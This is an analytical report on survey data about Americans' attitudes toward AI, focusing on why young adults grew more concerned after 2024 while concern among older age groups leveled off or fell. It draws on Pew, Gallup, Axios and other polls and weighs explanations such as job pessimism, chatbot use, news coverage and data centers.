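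People aged 30 to 49 are the best comparison for testing whether using AI makes people more wary of it, because they use chatbots about as much as young adults do, and for similar purposes. About half of each group uses them to search for information, about four in ten of those with jobs use them at work, and about a third use them to make or edit images. The groups differ most clearly in seeking emotional support from chatbots, which 20% of young adults and 13% of people aged 30 to 49 do. Yet young adults were 9 points more likely to expect AI to harm society, so the amount of use can't explain that difference.

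Trouble using AI tools doesn't explain young adults' wariness either. They were the most confident age group, with 31% extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 30 to 49. Young adults also don't stand out in their views on the pace of AI, since 61% to 65% of every age group think it is advancing too quickly.

### Creativity and relationships

Creativity is the only area where young adults' own experience seems worse than other people's. When Pew asked whether using chatbots helped or hurt their creativity, 25% of young adults said it helped and 20% said it hurt. Those are percentages of all young adults, including the third who don't use chatbots. The table excludes non-users by dividing each percentage by the share of the age group that uses chatbots.

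| Age | Users who say chatbots help their creativity (%) | Users who say chatbots hurt it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 38 | 30 |
| 30–49 | 44 | 23 |
| 50–64 | 48 | 17 |
| 65+ | 43 | 9 |

This is the best evidence in Pew's data that using AI could make young people warier, because users are reporting effects they have noticed in themselves. But the effect would be limited, since even if everyone who reported harm to their creativity was also more concerned than excited about AI, they would make up 20 of the 55 points. Gottfried and colleagues found little difference by age in whether people thought chatbots helped or hurt their productivity or relationships. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots made them more productive and only 5% said less, according to the survey's main report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

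Young adults are more pessimistic than older adults about what AI will do to people in general. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of young adults thought the growing use of AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of adults 65 and older. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 58% and 40%. Young adults were also more likely to be extremely or very concerned that people would become less able to do things on their own (57% to 46%). Older adults were again more likely to be unsure about creativity and relationships, so the gaps on those two questions overstate how much the generations disagree.

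Three times as many young adults expected AI to damage people's creativity (61%) as said it was damaging their own (20%). This gap resembles the one between views of the country's jobs and views of one's own. The two questions came from separate surveys, and one asked about the future while the other asked about the present. Still, a gap that large suggests that much of the worry comes from something other than personal experience, possibly from watching classmates or from things people have read.

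Pew has published these results for only one year each, so they can't show whether worry about creativity or relationships has grown. Gallup has asked young people similar questions in two consecutive years.

### A year of fading excitement

Gallup worked with the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education programs, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education companies, on the early 2026 survey that found rising anger among Gen Z. Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* describes the previous round, which covered 3,465 people aged 13 to 28 in March 2025.

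Both rounds covered people born between 1997 and 2012, who were a year older the second time. People entering the age group therefore can't have caused the changes, as they could in Pew's youngest group. However, 695 of the 1,572 respondents in 2026 were 14 to 18, so the results describe teenagers as well as young adults. Gallup reached these younger respondents through parents on its panel.

Respondents said whether they agreed that AI made them feel each of several emotions. The table combines "agree" and "strongly agree." The 2026 figures come from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026).

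| AI makes me feel | All, 2025 (%) | All, 2026 (%) | Daily users, 2026 (%) | Non-users, 2026 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excited | 36 | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| Curious | Not asked | 49 | 69 | 28 |
| Anxious | 41 | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | 18 | 59 |

The margin of error for a change in the whole group is about 4 points, so the declines in excitement and hope and the rise in anger are too large to attribute to chance. Anxiety didn't change.

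Gallup asked about each emotion separately, so its results help show whether young people's fear of AI grew or their excitement faded, which Pew's question can't distinguish. Over this one year, excitement fell by 14 points while anxiety stayed the same. Some of Pew's 8-point rise in concern between June 2025 and June 2026 may therefore have come from young adults who had lost their enthusiasm but were no more anxious than before. Others may have become angry, and angry people would probably choose "more concerned than excited" too.

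The 2025 round also suggests who might choose Pew's middle answer. In it, 17% of Gen Z felt at least one of the two positive emotions and at least one of the two negative ones, and 27% felt none of the four.

### Users like AI more, but less than they did

Within Gen Z, the heaviest users of AI are the least hostile to it. Daily users were 11 times as likely as non-users to be excited about AI, and less than a third as likely to be angry. A popular reading of the survey is that some of the lowest approval of AI comes from the people who use it most, an argument that Kotaku, a video game news site, relayed from The Verge. This is true of Gen Z compared with older generations, but not of the heaviest users within Gen Z.

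The Up and Up, a newsletter about young people, reports a similar pattern within Gen Z, where those aged 14 to 21 use AI more regularly than those 22 and older and are less anxious about it. The older group is also more likely to be job hunting, so the difference in anxiety may have little to do with how much they use AI.

The link between use and approval could arise because people come to like AI by using it, or because people who like it choose to use it more. Gallup's 2025 report left both explanations open when it discussed the benefits that frequent users see in AI. Pew's data on adults of all ages suggest that choice plays a large part. Among those who didn't use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and roughly seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

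Daily users became less enthusiastic about AI, which suggests that using it doesn't reliably make people like it. The share of daily users who were excited fell 18 points in a year, from 62% to 44%, and the share who were hopeful fell 11 points, from 49% to 38%. The 2026 sample included only about 350 daily users, so the margin of error for these changes is roughly 9 points, but Gallup considers both declines significant.

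The decline among daily users doesn't prove that individual users became less excited, because the two survey rounds didn't necessarily include the same people. Some less enthusiastic people may have started using AI every day, perhaps because a school or employer expected it. But daily users grew only from 19% to 22% of Gen Z. If all the original daily users had stayed as excited as before, and none of the newcomers had been excited at all, 54% of the enlarged group would still have been excited. The actual figure was 10 points lower. Newcomers could explain the rest of the decline only if many of the original daily users had stopped using AI daily and less enthusiastic people had replaced them.

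Excitement fell among daily users of AI, and it also fell from 10% to 4% among people who never use it. Non-users can't have lost excitement through their own use, so the cause was probably something that reached both groups, such as news coverage, friends' opinions or the job market.

Anger grew mainly among people who don't use AI daily. Gallup found no significant change in anger among daily users, of whom 18% were angry in 2026. If the share had also been 18% the year before, anger among everyone else would have had to rise from about 23% to about 35% to produce the 9-point rise overall. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use makes young people angry.

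The share of Gen Z using AI at least weekly was 47% in 2025 and 51% in 2026, which Gallup treats as no change. Other surveys show more growth. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* cites a survey of nearly 2,500 people aged 18 to 28 in which 74% had used a chatbot in the past month, up from 58%. Pew also found that chatbot use had risen at every age since 2024. Occasional use may be spreading while regular use levels off. Either way, wider use among young people has not led to more approval of AI.

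Gallup calls frequency of use the strongest predictor of positive feelings about AI, but this does not show that use causes those feelings, because people who already like AI may choose to use it more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more, or give some people a reason to use AI and compare them with others.

### Does AI make learning harder?

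The most widely quoted result from the 2026 survey is that 80% of Gen Z think AI tools are likely to make learning more difficult, with 34% calling this very likely and 46% somewhat likely. The question was about "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster," which may have made respondents think of shortcuts, and it didn't include the possibility that AI might make learning easier.

Gallup found that 46% of Gen Z agreed that AI could help them learn faster, so at least 26% must have given both answers. The two views are compatible, since a student may get through a chapter faster with a chatbot's summary and still suspect that she will remember less of it, or that she is losing the habit of reading difficult texts.

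Other results show that worry about thinking skills is common, but they do not show that it is growing. The table gives the percentages who expected AI to help or hurt three of their own abilities. The 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs*.

| Ability | Help, 2025 | Help, 2026 | Hurt, 2025 | Hurt, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding accurate information | 43 | 37 | 38 | 39 |
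| Coming up with new ideas | 42 | 31 | 36 | 38 |
| Thinking carefully about information | 22 | 25 | 49 | 42 |

The share who expected AI to harm careful thinking was 7 points lower in 2026 than in 2025. Gallup doesn't count the difference as significant, although it looks large enough to be, given the published margins of error. Either way, concern about critical thinking didn't rise in the year that excitement about AI fell sharply.

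Young people did come to expect fewer benefits from AI. The share who thought it would help them come up with ideas fell by 11 points. Agreement that AI can speed up work fell from 66% to 56%, and agreement that it can speed up learning also fell, from 53%. Young people already saw the drawbacks in 2025, and a year later they saw fewer advantages. This fits the change in their emotions, with excitement down and anxiety flat. If using AI contributed to the shift, it most likely did so by lowering these expectations, as users may have found that the tools helped less than they had hoped. But Gallup didn't ask people why their answers had changed, and news coverage could also have lowered expectations.

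An October 2025 survey of 18- to 28-year-olds, led by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, found similar worries. Fortune (2026) reports that 79% of respondents believed AI makes people lazier and 62% were concerned that it makes people less smart. EMARKETER, citing the same survey, reports that 65% thought it weakens critical thinking. These questions were about people in general, not the respondents themselves.

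### Discouraged in class, expected at work

Teachers may punish students for using AI, while employers say they want people who can use it. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52% of K-12 students thought they would need to know how to use AI for college or other study after high school, and 48% thought they would need this skill in their careers.

Fortune (2026) argued in May that young people are suspicious of AI because it came to them as a mandate from adults, who "loved it first." As evidence, it cited that nearly three-quarters of K-12 students reported school rules on AI, up from 51% a year earlier. But school rules can forbid AI as well as require it, and only 28% of students said their school provided AI tools for schoolwork. Gallup also found that children whose parents use AI often are more likely to use it themselves. If adult enthusiasm put them off, we would expect the opposite.

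Schools have become more permissive. Among students whose school had rules on AI, the share allowed to use it for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. Rules also became more common, so the share of all K-12 students with explicit permission rose from about 28% to about 48%. Some of that permission depends on the teacher or the assignment, so a student may be allowed to use a chatbot in history but risk punishment for using it in English.

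Zach Hrynowski, the Gallup researcher who linked Gen Z's anger to entry-level work, told Education Week that students become less anxious and less angry when a trusted adult shows them good ways to use AI. *Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026) also quotes him on students who feel they must become familiar with AI "even if it makes me angry." Guidance may well help, but schools that offer it are likely to differ from other schools in many ways. In the 2025 survey, for example, students in wealthy counties were much more likely to attend schools with AI rules. Anger also rose across Gen Z in the same year that more schools allowed AI, so looser rules weren't enough to prevent it.

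Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026) reports that 41% of K-12 students thought most or all of their classmates used AI when they weren't supposed to, up from 32% the year before. A student who believes this may resent AI because she follows the rules, or she may use it reluctantly to keep up and so count as a user without being enthusiastic about it.

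Among employed members of Gen Z, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% in 2025. In the same group, 69% said they would trust work done without AI more than work done with its help, while 28% said the opposite.

### Booing at graduation

In May 2026, graduates at several universities booed commencement speakers who praised AI. According to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), students at Middle Tennessee State University booed Scott Borchetta, a record company executive, on May 9 when he said that AI was rewriting music production. He told them to "deal with it" and called AI a tool. On May 15, University of Arizona graduates repeatedly booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

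*The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026), an Associated Press story republished by Fortune, describes these and two other ceremonies. Schmidt spoke to about 10,000 graduates. He acknowledged their fear that "the jobs are evaporating" and called it rational, but told them they could shape how AI develops. At the University of Central Florida, the crowd booed when Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, called AI the next industrial revolution. It cheered when she said that AI had not been a factor in people's lives only a few years earlier, then jeered when she said that everyone now had it in their hands.

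Students at Marquette University in Milwaukee had petitioned for a different speaker before Chris Duffey, who promotes AI for the software company Adobe, took the stage. Sami Wargo, a digital media graduate who joined in the booing, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that AI was a growing threat to her class's jobs. She had applied for about 30 positions without success. Many of the ads asked for people who could "collaborate with AI," and she didn't know what that meant because most of her classes had banned it.

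Olivia Malone, who graduated from Arizona, called Schmidt's speech disrespectful for a similar reason. She said the university had discouraged students from using AI and penalized those who did, then chose a champion of AI to address them. She also compared the speech to a long advertisement for Gemini, Google's chatbot.

Crowd noise is a poor measure of opinion, since a few hundred people can make enough to fill a stadium. At Arizona, some of the anger was about Schmidt himself. Malone said people around her were shouting about his name appearing in files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which doesn't in itself imply wrongdoing. But the four ceremonies were in different states and had different speakers, so objections to one man can't explain the noise at all of them.

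Rogelberg (2026), a reporter at Fortune, observes that college students' attitudes toward AI can seem paradoxical because many who object to it also use it. Gallup's figures make this less puzzling. Anger is most common among those who never use AI, so some of the people booing may hardly use it. Others may use it because they think they have to, which Hrynowski described to Axios as "reticent acceptance." Neither Malone nor Wargo told the AP that using AI had put her off it. Both complained that their universities had kept them from using AI and then invited someone to celebrate it.

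## Is worry about AI part of a wider pessimism among the young?

Some of the booing at Arizona was about Eric Schmidt himself, and young people's answers to pollsters may also reflect unhappiness with things other than AI, such as rent, politics and the job market. If AI has become one target of a general discontent, concern about it could rise even if young people's views of the technology itself changed little.

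### Thumbs down on everything

Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the polling company Generation Lab, makes the clearest case that young people's worry about AI is part of a wider pessimism. His company and Axios surveyed 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 from July 29 to August 4, 2026. In Axios' *Youth poll*, Beschloss calls the respondents "kind of thumbs-down on everything," including the president, the economy and both political parties. He says AI is a big disruptor and "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause."

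The poll found widespread discontent. Almost half of respondents (48%) called the national economy "poor", and 78% thought finding a job would be very (35%) or somewhat (43%) difficult. Nearly everyone (96%) was concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities, including 40% who were extremely concerned. More than half named owning a home as a top goal, but only about half expected to own one within ten years. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's performance. When asked which party would do more to lower the cost of living, respondents most often answered neither (36%).

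Twenty-seven percent believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The true share of young people who have lost jobs this way is surely much lower, but the two figures don't conflict, because many people can know the same laid-off worker. Suppose 3% of young people had lost a job to AI, spread evenly across the country. Someone who knew nine others well would then have a 26% chance that she or at least one of them had lost a job this way (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If the true share were 1%, she would need to know about 30 people for a similar chance, which is not unusual.

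Respondents may also be wrong about why someone lost a job. A person whose friend was laid off usually has only the friend's account, and the friend may have only the employer's. Fortune (2026) reports that some skeptics think companies have blamed AI for job cuts they made for other reasons. The 27% is therefore better evidence of how often young people hear that someone lost a job to AI than of how often this actually happened.

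In the same poll, 71% said they were as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, or more so. This is compatible with the rise in concern. The 71% includes anyone who disliked AI in 2025 and disliked it just as much in 2026, and the remaining 29% could easily account for Pew's 8-point rise over roughly the same year. People can also become more comfortable using a chatbot while worrying more about its effects.

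A single poll can show that young people are unhappy about many things, but not that one kind of unhappiness caused another. If general discontent caused the shift, young people's views of other things should have worsened at about the same time as their views of AI, and by more than older people's did.

### Did everything fall together?

Over the whole period, young adults became gloomier about the country. In the Harvard Youth Poll, the share who thought the country was headed in the right direction fell from 26% in March 2021 to 9% in fall 2026, according to Peck and Talev.

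Gallup's *Young Americans' Job Market Pessimism Stands Out Globally* (2026) reports that 43% of Americans aged 15 to 34 thought 2025 was a good time to find a job where they lived, down from 55% in 2024 and about 70% in 2023. The US sample has only about 1,000 people. If a third were under 35, the margin of error for a change in that group would be about 11 points. The two yearly declines would only just exceed that, but the two-year fall of about 27 points would be far larger.

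The timing of young people's pessimism about jobs only partly matches the rise in concern about AI. Concern first jumped between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, when young people still thought well of the job market. Their view of it then worsened by 15 points in 2024, while concern about AI slipped from 42% to 39%. Both got worse together only in 2025. Discontent might take a year to spread to AI, but an explanation that allows for any delay is hard to test. *Young Americans are more pessimistic about jobs than their parents* (Riccardi, 2026) describes a separate Gallup survey that fits better, in which pessimism about jobs emerged at the end of 2024, just before the second rise in concern appeared.

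The age pattern also fits. The table compares changes in points between 2023 and 2025, using the closest age groups available.

| Gallup age group | Good time to find a job | Pew age group | More concerned than excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15–34 | −27 | 18–29 | +5 |
| 35–54 | −15 | 30–49 | 0 |
| 55+ | −6 | 50–64 and 65+ | −7 and −5 |

The more an age group's view of the job market worsened, the worse the change in its view of AI. The table covers only three groups, so it is suggestive at most. But the US also has unusual age gaps on both jobs and AI. Across the wealthy countries of the OECD, people under 35 are more positive about finding work than people 55 and older, by 51% to 42%. In the US, younger people are less positive than older people by 21 points, the widest gap in the 141 countries Gallup surveyed. Pew found in 2025 that young people in most countries were much less concerned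 about AI than older people, while the American age gap was fairly small.

Pessimism about jobs is narrower than pessimism in general, and broader measures of economic confidence don't show young people to be less confident than their elders. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveys consumers every month about business conditions, jobs and their expected income. *Gen Z and young millennials are the only ones feeling good* (Pringle, 2026) reports that people under 35 were the most confident age group in February 2026, that their confidence was growing, and that Gen Z had been the most confident generation since about the summer of 2023. In November 2025, confidence rose among people under 35 and fell among everyone older, according to Fox Business' *Consumer confidence falls sharply as Americans worry about the economy*. Young people's concern about AI rose by 8 points between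 the June 2025 and June 2026 surveys.

Other polls find more pessimism among the young. Riccardi cites an April 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults under 35 called the economy poor, compared with about 6 in 10 of those 55 and older. Both results could be right, because the questions differ. A 24-year-old can think the national economy is terrible and still expect to earn more in six months, since most people's pay rises quickly at that age. Some of the difference may also come from who answers. The Conference Board's *US Consumer Confidence Improved Again in November* refers to "householders" under 35, which suggests that young people living with their parents carry less weight in the results, and those young people are probably more likely to be looking for work.

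General pessimism also doesn't explain young adults' views of AI in the earlier years. Gallup's *Economic Confidence Sinks Further, Worst Since 2022* puts all adults' economic confidence at −45 in May 2026, on a scale from −100 to +100. It was lower, at −58, in June 2022. Six months later, only 29% of young adults were mainly concerned about AI, the smallest share in Pew's series. In 2022, most people may not have heard enough about AI for general unhappiness to make them worry about it. That doesn't explain the summer of 2024, when ChatGPT was well known and young adults' concern was no higher than the year before.

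### Gloomy about 2050, not about tomorrow

Pew also asked about the national mood in several surveys between July 2025 and April 2026. The figures below are percentages of each age group and come from *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026).

| View | 18–29 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic when thinking ahead to 2050 | 42 | 55 |
| US economy will be stronger by 2050 | 36 | 50 |
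| System of government will work better by 2050 | 37 | 53 |
| Satisfied with how things are going in the country | 28 | 31 |
| Country's best years are ahead | 41 | 42 |
| This year will be better than last year | 52 | 49 |
| Happy when thinking about the future | 59 | 48 |

Young adults are more pessimistic than the oldest adults about how the country will be in 25 years, but not about the present or the year ahead. They are also happier when they think about the future in general. Saying that young adults give a "thumbs-down on everything" therefore overstates how much they differ from older people, who are just as dissatisfied with the country.

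The long-range answers do support a weaker version of Beschloss's argument. Young adults were 13 points less likely than people 65 and older to be optimistic about 2050. In Pew's February survey, they were also 13 points more likely to expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years. Some of young adults' apparent pessimism about AI in particular may reflect how they now answer most questions about the distant future.

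Whether this outlook has been getting worse is less clear. Since 2023, the share of all adults who expect a stronger economy by 2050 has risen 11 points, and the share who expect less political division has risen 12. Smith and colleagues report these changes only for adults as a whole, so the trend may not hold for young adults.

Comparing AI with other technologies would better test whether the worry is part of a wider pessimism. If young people's views of social media, electric cars and gene editing had soured just as much since 2024, a general mood would be the obvious explanation, but none of these polls tracks young adults' views of other technologies in that way. For adults of all ages, there is some evidence of negative views specific to AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI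 scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences.

### Which way does the influence run?

Where pessimism about jobs and concern about AI rose together, the concern may have caused some of the pessimism. Benedict Vigers, who analyzed the job-market figures for Gallup, found the biggest drop in optimism among educated young people who weren't yet working full time. In Axios' *America's job market optimism gap is the worst in the world* (2026), he says there is probably "a fair amount of sort of AI baked into that decline." Gallup's survey didn't ask about AI, so this is his interpretation. If he is right, pessimism about jobs can't fully explain concern about AI.

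Worry about AI can also spread to politics. In experiments by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, people read about a future where AI either replaces human workers or creates jobs. Those who read that AI would replace workers expressed significantly less trust in democratic institutions, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Young people in Axios's poll are unhappy with AI, politicians and the economy, which is consistent with discontent spreading either to AI or from it.

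In an August 2026 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry for reasons that "go back decades and AI is just the latest iteration of it." He was rejecting the charge that his own warnings had turned the public against AI (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*), so he had an interest in tracing the distrust to older causes.

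Decades-old distrust can help explain why so many Americans are wary of AI, but it can't by itself explain why young adults became much warier after 2024. For distrust to explain that change, it would have to have grown recently among young adults. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell sharply in the past year, but that measure is specific to AI, so it is weak evidence about distrust in general. Among adults of all ages, the share who don't trust the federal government to act in society's interest rose from 69% to 74%, according to Bentley University.

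### Headlines and executives' forecasts

Axios wrote in August that alarming headlines and predictions of a job-loss "bloodbath" were "clearly influencing the bad vibes," but gave no evidence of an effect. The word "bloodbath" came from the headline of its own article, "Behind the Curtain: A white-collar bloodbath" (May 28, 2025), in which Amodei gave the best-known warning of this kind. According to Fortune (2025), he said AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push US unemployment as high as 20%.

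Pew's next survey began about two weeks after Amodei's forecast and found young adults' concern up 8 points from the year before, so the forecast could have contributed. But it can't have caused the 9-point rise in the share of young adults who told Gallup and Bentley that AI did more harm than good, because that 2025 survey was finished by mid-May, before the forecast. Earlier warnings may have contributed to that rise.

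Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, later predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months (Fortune, 2026). But in May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had been "wrong" to expect AI to wipe out whole categories of jobs and that he had thought it would have eliminated more entry-level work by then (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026). A month later, Pew found young adults more concerned than ever. One reassuring statement was unlikely to outweigh the rest of that spring's news, which included nearly 8,000 layoffs at Meta.

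Young people may doubt what the executives say. A CNBC and Generation Lab survey, described in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), found that about three-quarters of young Americans didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrusted Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. But people who distrust an executive's motives can still believe him when he says his product will take their jobs.

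Experiments suggest that warnings have some effect. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three messages predicting that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the messages, taken together, increased concern about unemployment caused by technology. Earlier dates generally didn't increase concern more than later ones, which casts some doubt on the idea that predictions like Suleyman's frighten people because the predicted events are so close. The results don't show how long the effect lasts or what happens when people hear such warnings every week.

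Research on news coverage is less direct. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI emphasizes caution more than coverage elsewhere, but much of the difference disappears after accounting for how negative the articles are overall. It did not measure the coverage's effect on readers. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that Swiss people became less accepting of AI between 2022 and 2023. It suggests that media coverage played a major role but does not test this. Walter and colleagues found that Americans' media habits predicted their views of AI much less well than their views of climate science.

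No published study appears to have measured how much headlines or executives' forecasts added to young adults' concern after 2024. Any such effect would have to be stronger on the young, since people in their fifties saw much of the same news and became less concerned. Warnings about entry-level jobs could affect young people more because few people in their fifties are looking for such jobs, although their children may be.

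### Electricity and water

Some objections to AI, such as environmental ones, have little to do with jobs or general pessimism. Marco Marabelli, the Bentley professor, attributes some of young people's distrust to data centers' use of electricity and water, which he says contributes to global warming.

The timing is plausible, since technology companies have been building data centers rapidly. In a May 2026 Gallup survey cited by Platformer (2026), 71% of Americans opposed having a data center built in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. But people can object to a data center because of noise or electricity bills, and Platformer gives no figures by age.

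In an online experiment, the economist Abel Brodeur and his coauthors found that describing AI in environmental terms can change what people believe about it. This makes Marabelli's explanation possible but doesn't show that it accounts for much of the shift. In 2021, the reasons people most often gave Pew for their concern were job loss and privacy. To find out how many young adults now think of power plants and water supplies when they worry about AI, Pew would have to ask them again to explain their concern in their own words.

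## Why did concern stop rising among people over 30?

Pew does not explain why concern stopped rising among Americans 30 and older. McClain and Park report only that it rose mainly in the first two years. Commentators have pointed to familiarity with the technology, secure careers and party politics, mostly while explaining something else. Each explanation fits one or two of the three older age groups but not all of them, because concern took a different course in each.

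### Three paths instead of one plateau

As a group, people 30 and older were slightly less concerned in 2026 than in 2023. If adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population, Pew's national figures imply that concern among everyone else fell about 3 percentage points, to about 51%. The table shows the change in concern over three periods, in percentage points.

| Age | Nov 2021 to Dec 2022 | Dec 2022 to Aug 2023 | Aug 2023 to June 2026 |
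| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | −2 | +13 | +13 |
| 30–49 | 0 | +14 | +3 |
| 50–64 | +2 | +16 | −12 |
| 65+ | +2 | +16 | −2 |

In June 2026, Pew Research Center put the margin of error at 3.1 points for people aged 30 to 49, 3.5 for those aged 50 to 64 and 3.9 for those 65 and older. Even if the much larger 2023 survey was no more precise, the changes since then would have margins of only about 4 to 6 points. The 3-point rise and the 2-point fall could therefore be chance, but the 12-point fall among people aged 50 to 64 could not. It is fair to say that concern stopped rising in the other two groups, but in this one it fell.

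Nearly all of the decline in concern among 50-to-64-year-olds between 2023 and 2026 was matched by a rise in the mixed answer, from about a third of the group to about 45%. The share who were mainly excited barely changed, from 7% to 8%.

Gizmodo's *People From 50- to 61-Years-Old Are Reportedly the Least Freaked Out* is one of the few articles about this group. It calls the fall a "puzzling quirk" and offers no cause, but notes that the group's membership changes. About 19% of the group was replaced between the 2023 and 2026 surveys, as some people turned 65 and others turned 50. If the people who left were as concerned as the oldest group had been in 2023 (61%), and the people who joined were as concerned as those aged 30 to 49 had been (48%), replacement would have lowered concern by about 2.5 points (0.19 × 13). The other 9 or 10 points of the fall must have come mostly from people who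 changed their answer.

Other polls don't show people in their fifties to be especially unconcerned about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 40% of people aged 50 to 64 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, Gen X, which mostly overlaps with this age group, was about as likely as baby boomers to expect more harm than good. Neither poll has comparable figures for the group from 2023, so they can't rule out a fall in concern, but so far the only evidence of one comes from Pew's question.

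### A one-time reaction to ChatGPT?

Most of the 2021–2023 rise in concern among people over 30 took place in less than eight months, between Pew's second and third surveys, though the end of the rise is harder to date. Pew held the second survey on December 12–18, 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the third from July 31 to August 6, 2023. Among people aged 30 to 49, the whole 14-point rise came between those two surveys. In each of the two oldest groups, 16 points of the 18-point rise did.

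Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) links the jump to ChatGPT, which it says first made AI an inescapable topic in the news. On this reading, most people formed their first real opinion of AI in 2023, and older people had little reason to revise theirs afterward.

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, gave a related explanation at the time. In TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, he says that people who answered Pew's question in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies." If the meaning of "AI" changed once, concern should have risen once and then leveled off.

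Answers to another Pew question give his idea some support. Kennedy and colleagues report that 27% of adults said in December 2022 that they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 22% said so in February 2024. AI can hardly have become rarer in those 14 months. More likely, people had begun to take "AI" to mean chatbots, which most of them didn't use, rather than spam filters and shopping recommendations.

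Awareness of AI also kept growing after concern leveled off. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, while concern slipped from 52% to 50%. Awareness and concern had risen together in 2023, but what people heard later didn't alarm them the way the earlier news had.

There are signs that older people's worry continued to grow after 2023 in ways Pew's question misses. If it did, a one-time reaction is the wrong explanation. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of voters, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Among voters under 30, the rise was 13 points. If they were a fifth of all voters, worry among older voters must have risen by 5 or 6 points. Unlike Pew, Fox asks how worried people are, so its poll can detect increases in the degree of worry.

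Annenberg found a sharper change in whether people would support or oppose new data centers in their area. It surveyed largely the same people twice in 2026, about four months apart.

| Age | Opposed, Feb–March (%) | Opposed, June–July (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 58 | 70 |
| 30–49 | 52 | 60 |
| 50–64 | 45 | 58 |
| 65+ | 41 | 57 |

Opposition grew at least as much among people 50 and older as among the young. Over the same months, the share of all adults who expected AI to harm the country didn't change significantly. Older people can evidently turn against something AI companies do without becoming more negative about AI in general, so steady answers to a general question don't mean their views have settled.

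A one-time reaction also doesn't explain the fall in concern at ages 50 to 64. If the initial alarm wore off in that group, it should also have worn off among people 65 and older, but their concern was back at 59% in 2026 after dipping to 56% in 2025.

### Familiarity with chatbots

In the same 2023 article, Castro says that people's concerns about a technology typically "dissipate as they become more familiar with it." He was stating a general rule, before concern among people over 30 had stopped rising, and TechNewsWorld observed that AI seemed to be an exception. Many older people have since tried chatbots for the first time, which allows a rough test of the rule.

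Kennedy and colleagues found in June 2025 that 62% of people who interacted with AI less than several times a week were mainly concerned, compared with 42% of those who interacted with it several times a day or more. The table compares the actual changes in concern with the changes we would expect if using AI caused the whole 20-point difference and each new chatbot user became 20 points less likely to be mainly concerned. The chatbot use figures come from Gottfried and colleagues.

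| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 (%) | Use chatbots, 2026 (%) | Predicted change in concern (points) | Actual change, 2024–2026 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 55 | 66 | −2 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 41 | 61 | −4 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 25 | 42 | −3 | −9 |
| 65+ | 12 | 23 | −2 | 0 |

The prediction clearly matches the direction of change only for people aged 50 to 64, where it accounts for just a third of the fall in concern. Concern rose slightly among people aged 30 to 49, even though their chatbot use grew the most. The assumption also probably overstates the effect of using AI, since people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

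Chatbot use may have grown somewhat more than it appears, because Pew changed the question. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and in 2026 it asked everyone whether they ever use them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might have answered yes to the first question and no to the second. But the growth would have to be about three times as large as it appears to account for the whole fall in concern at ages 50 to 64.

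For first-time chatbot users in their fifties to account for the 9-point fall on their own, more than half of them would have had to stop being mainly concerned. They may have found chatbots unusually reassuring, but it would be odd if the same experience had not reassured people a few years older.

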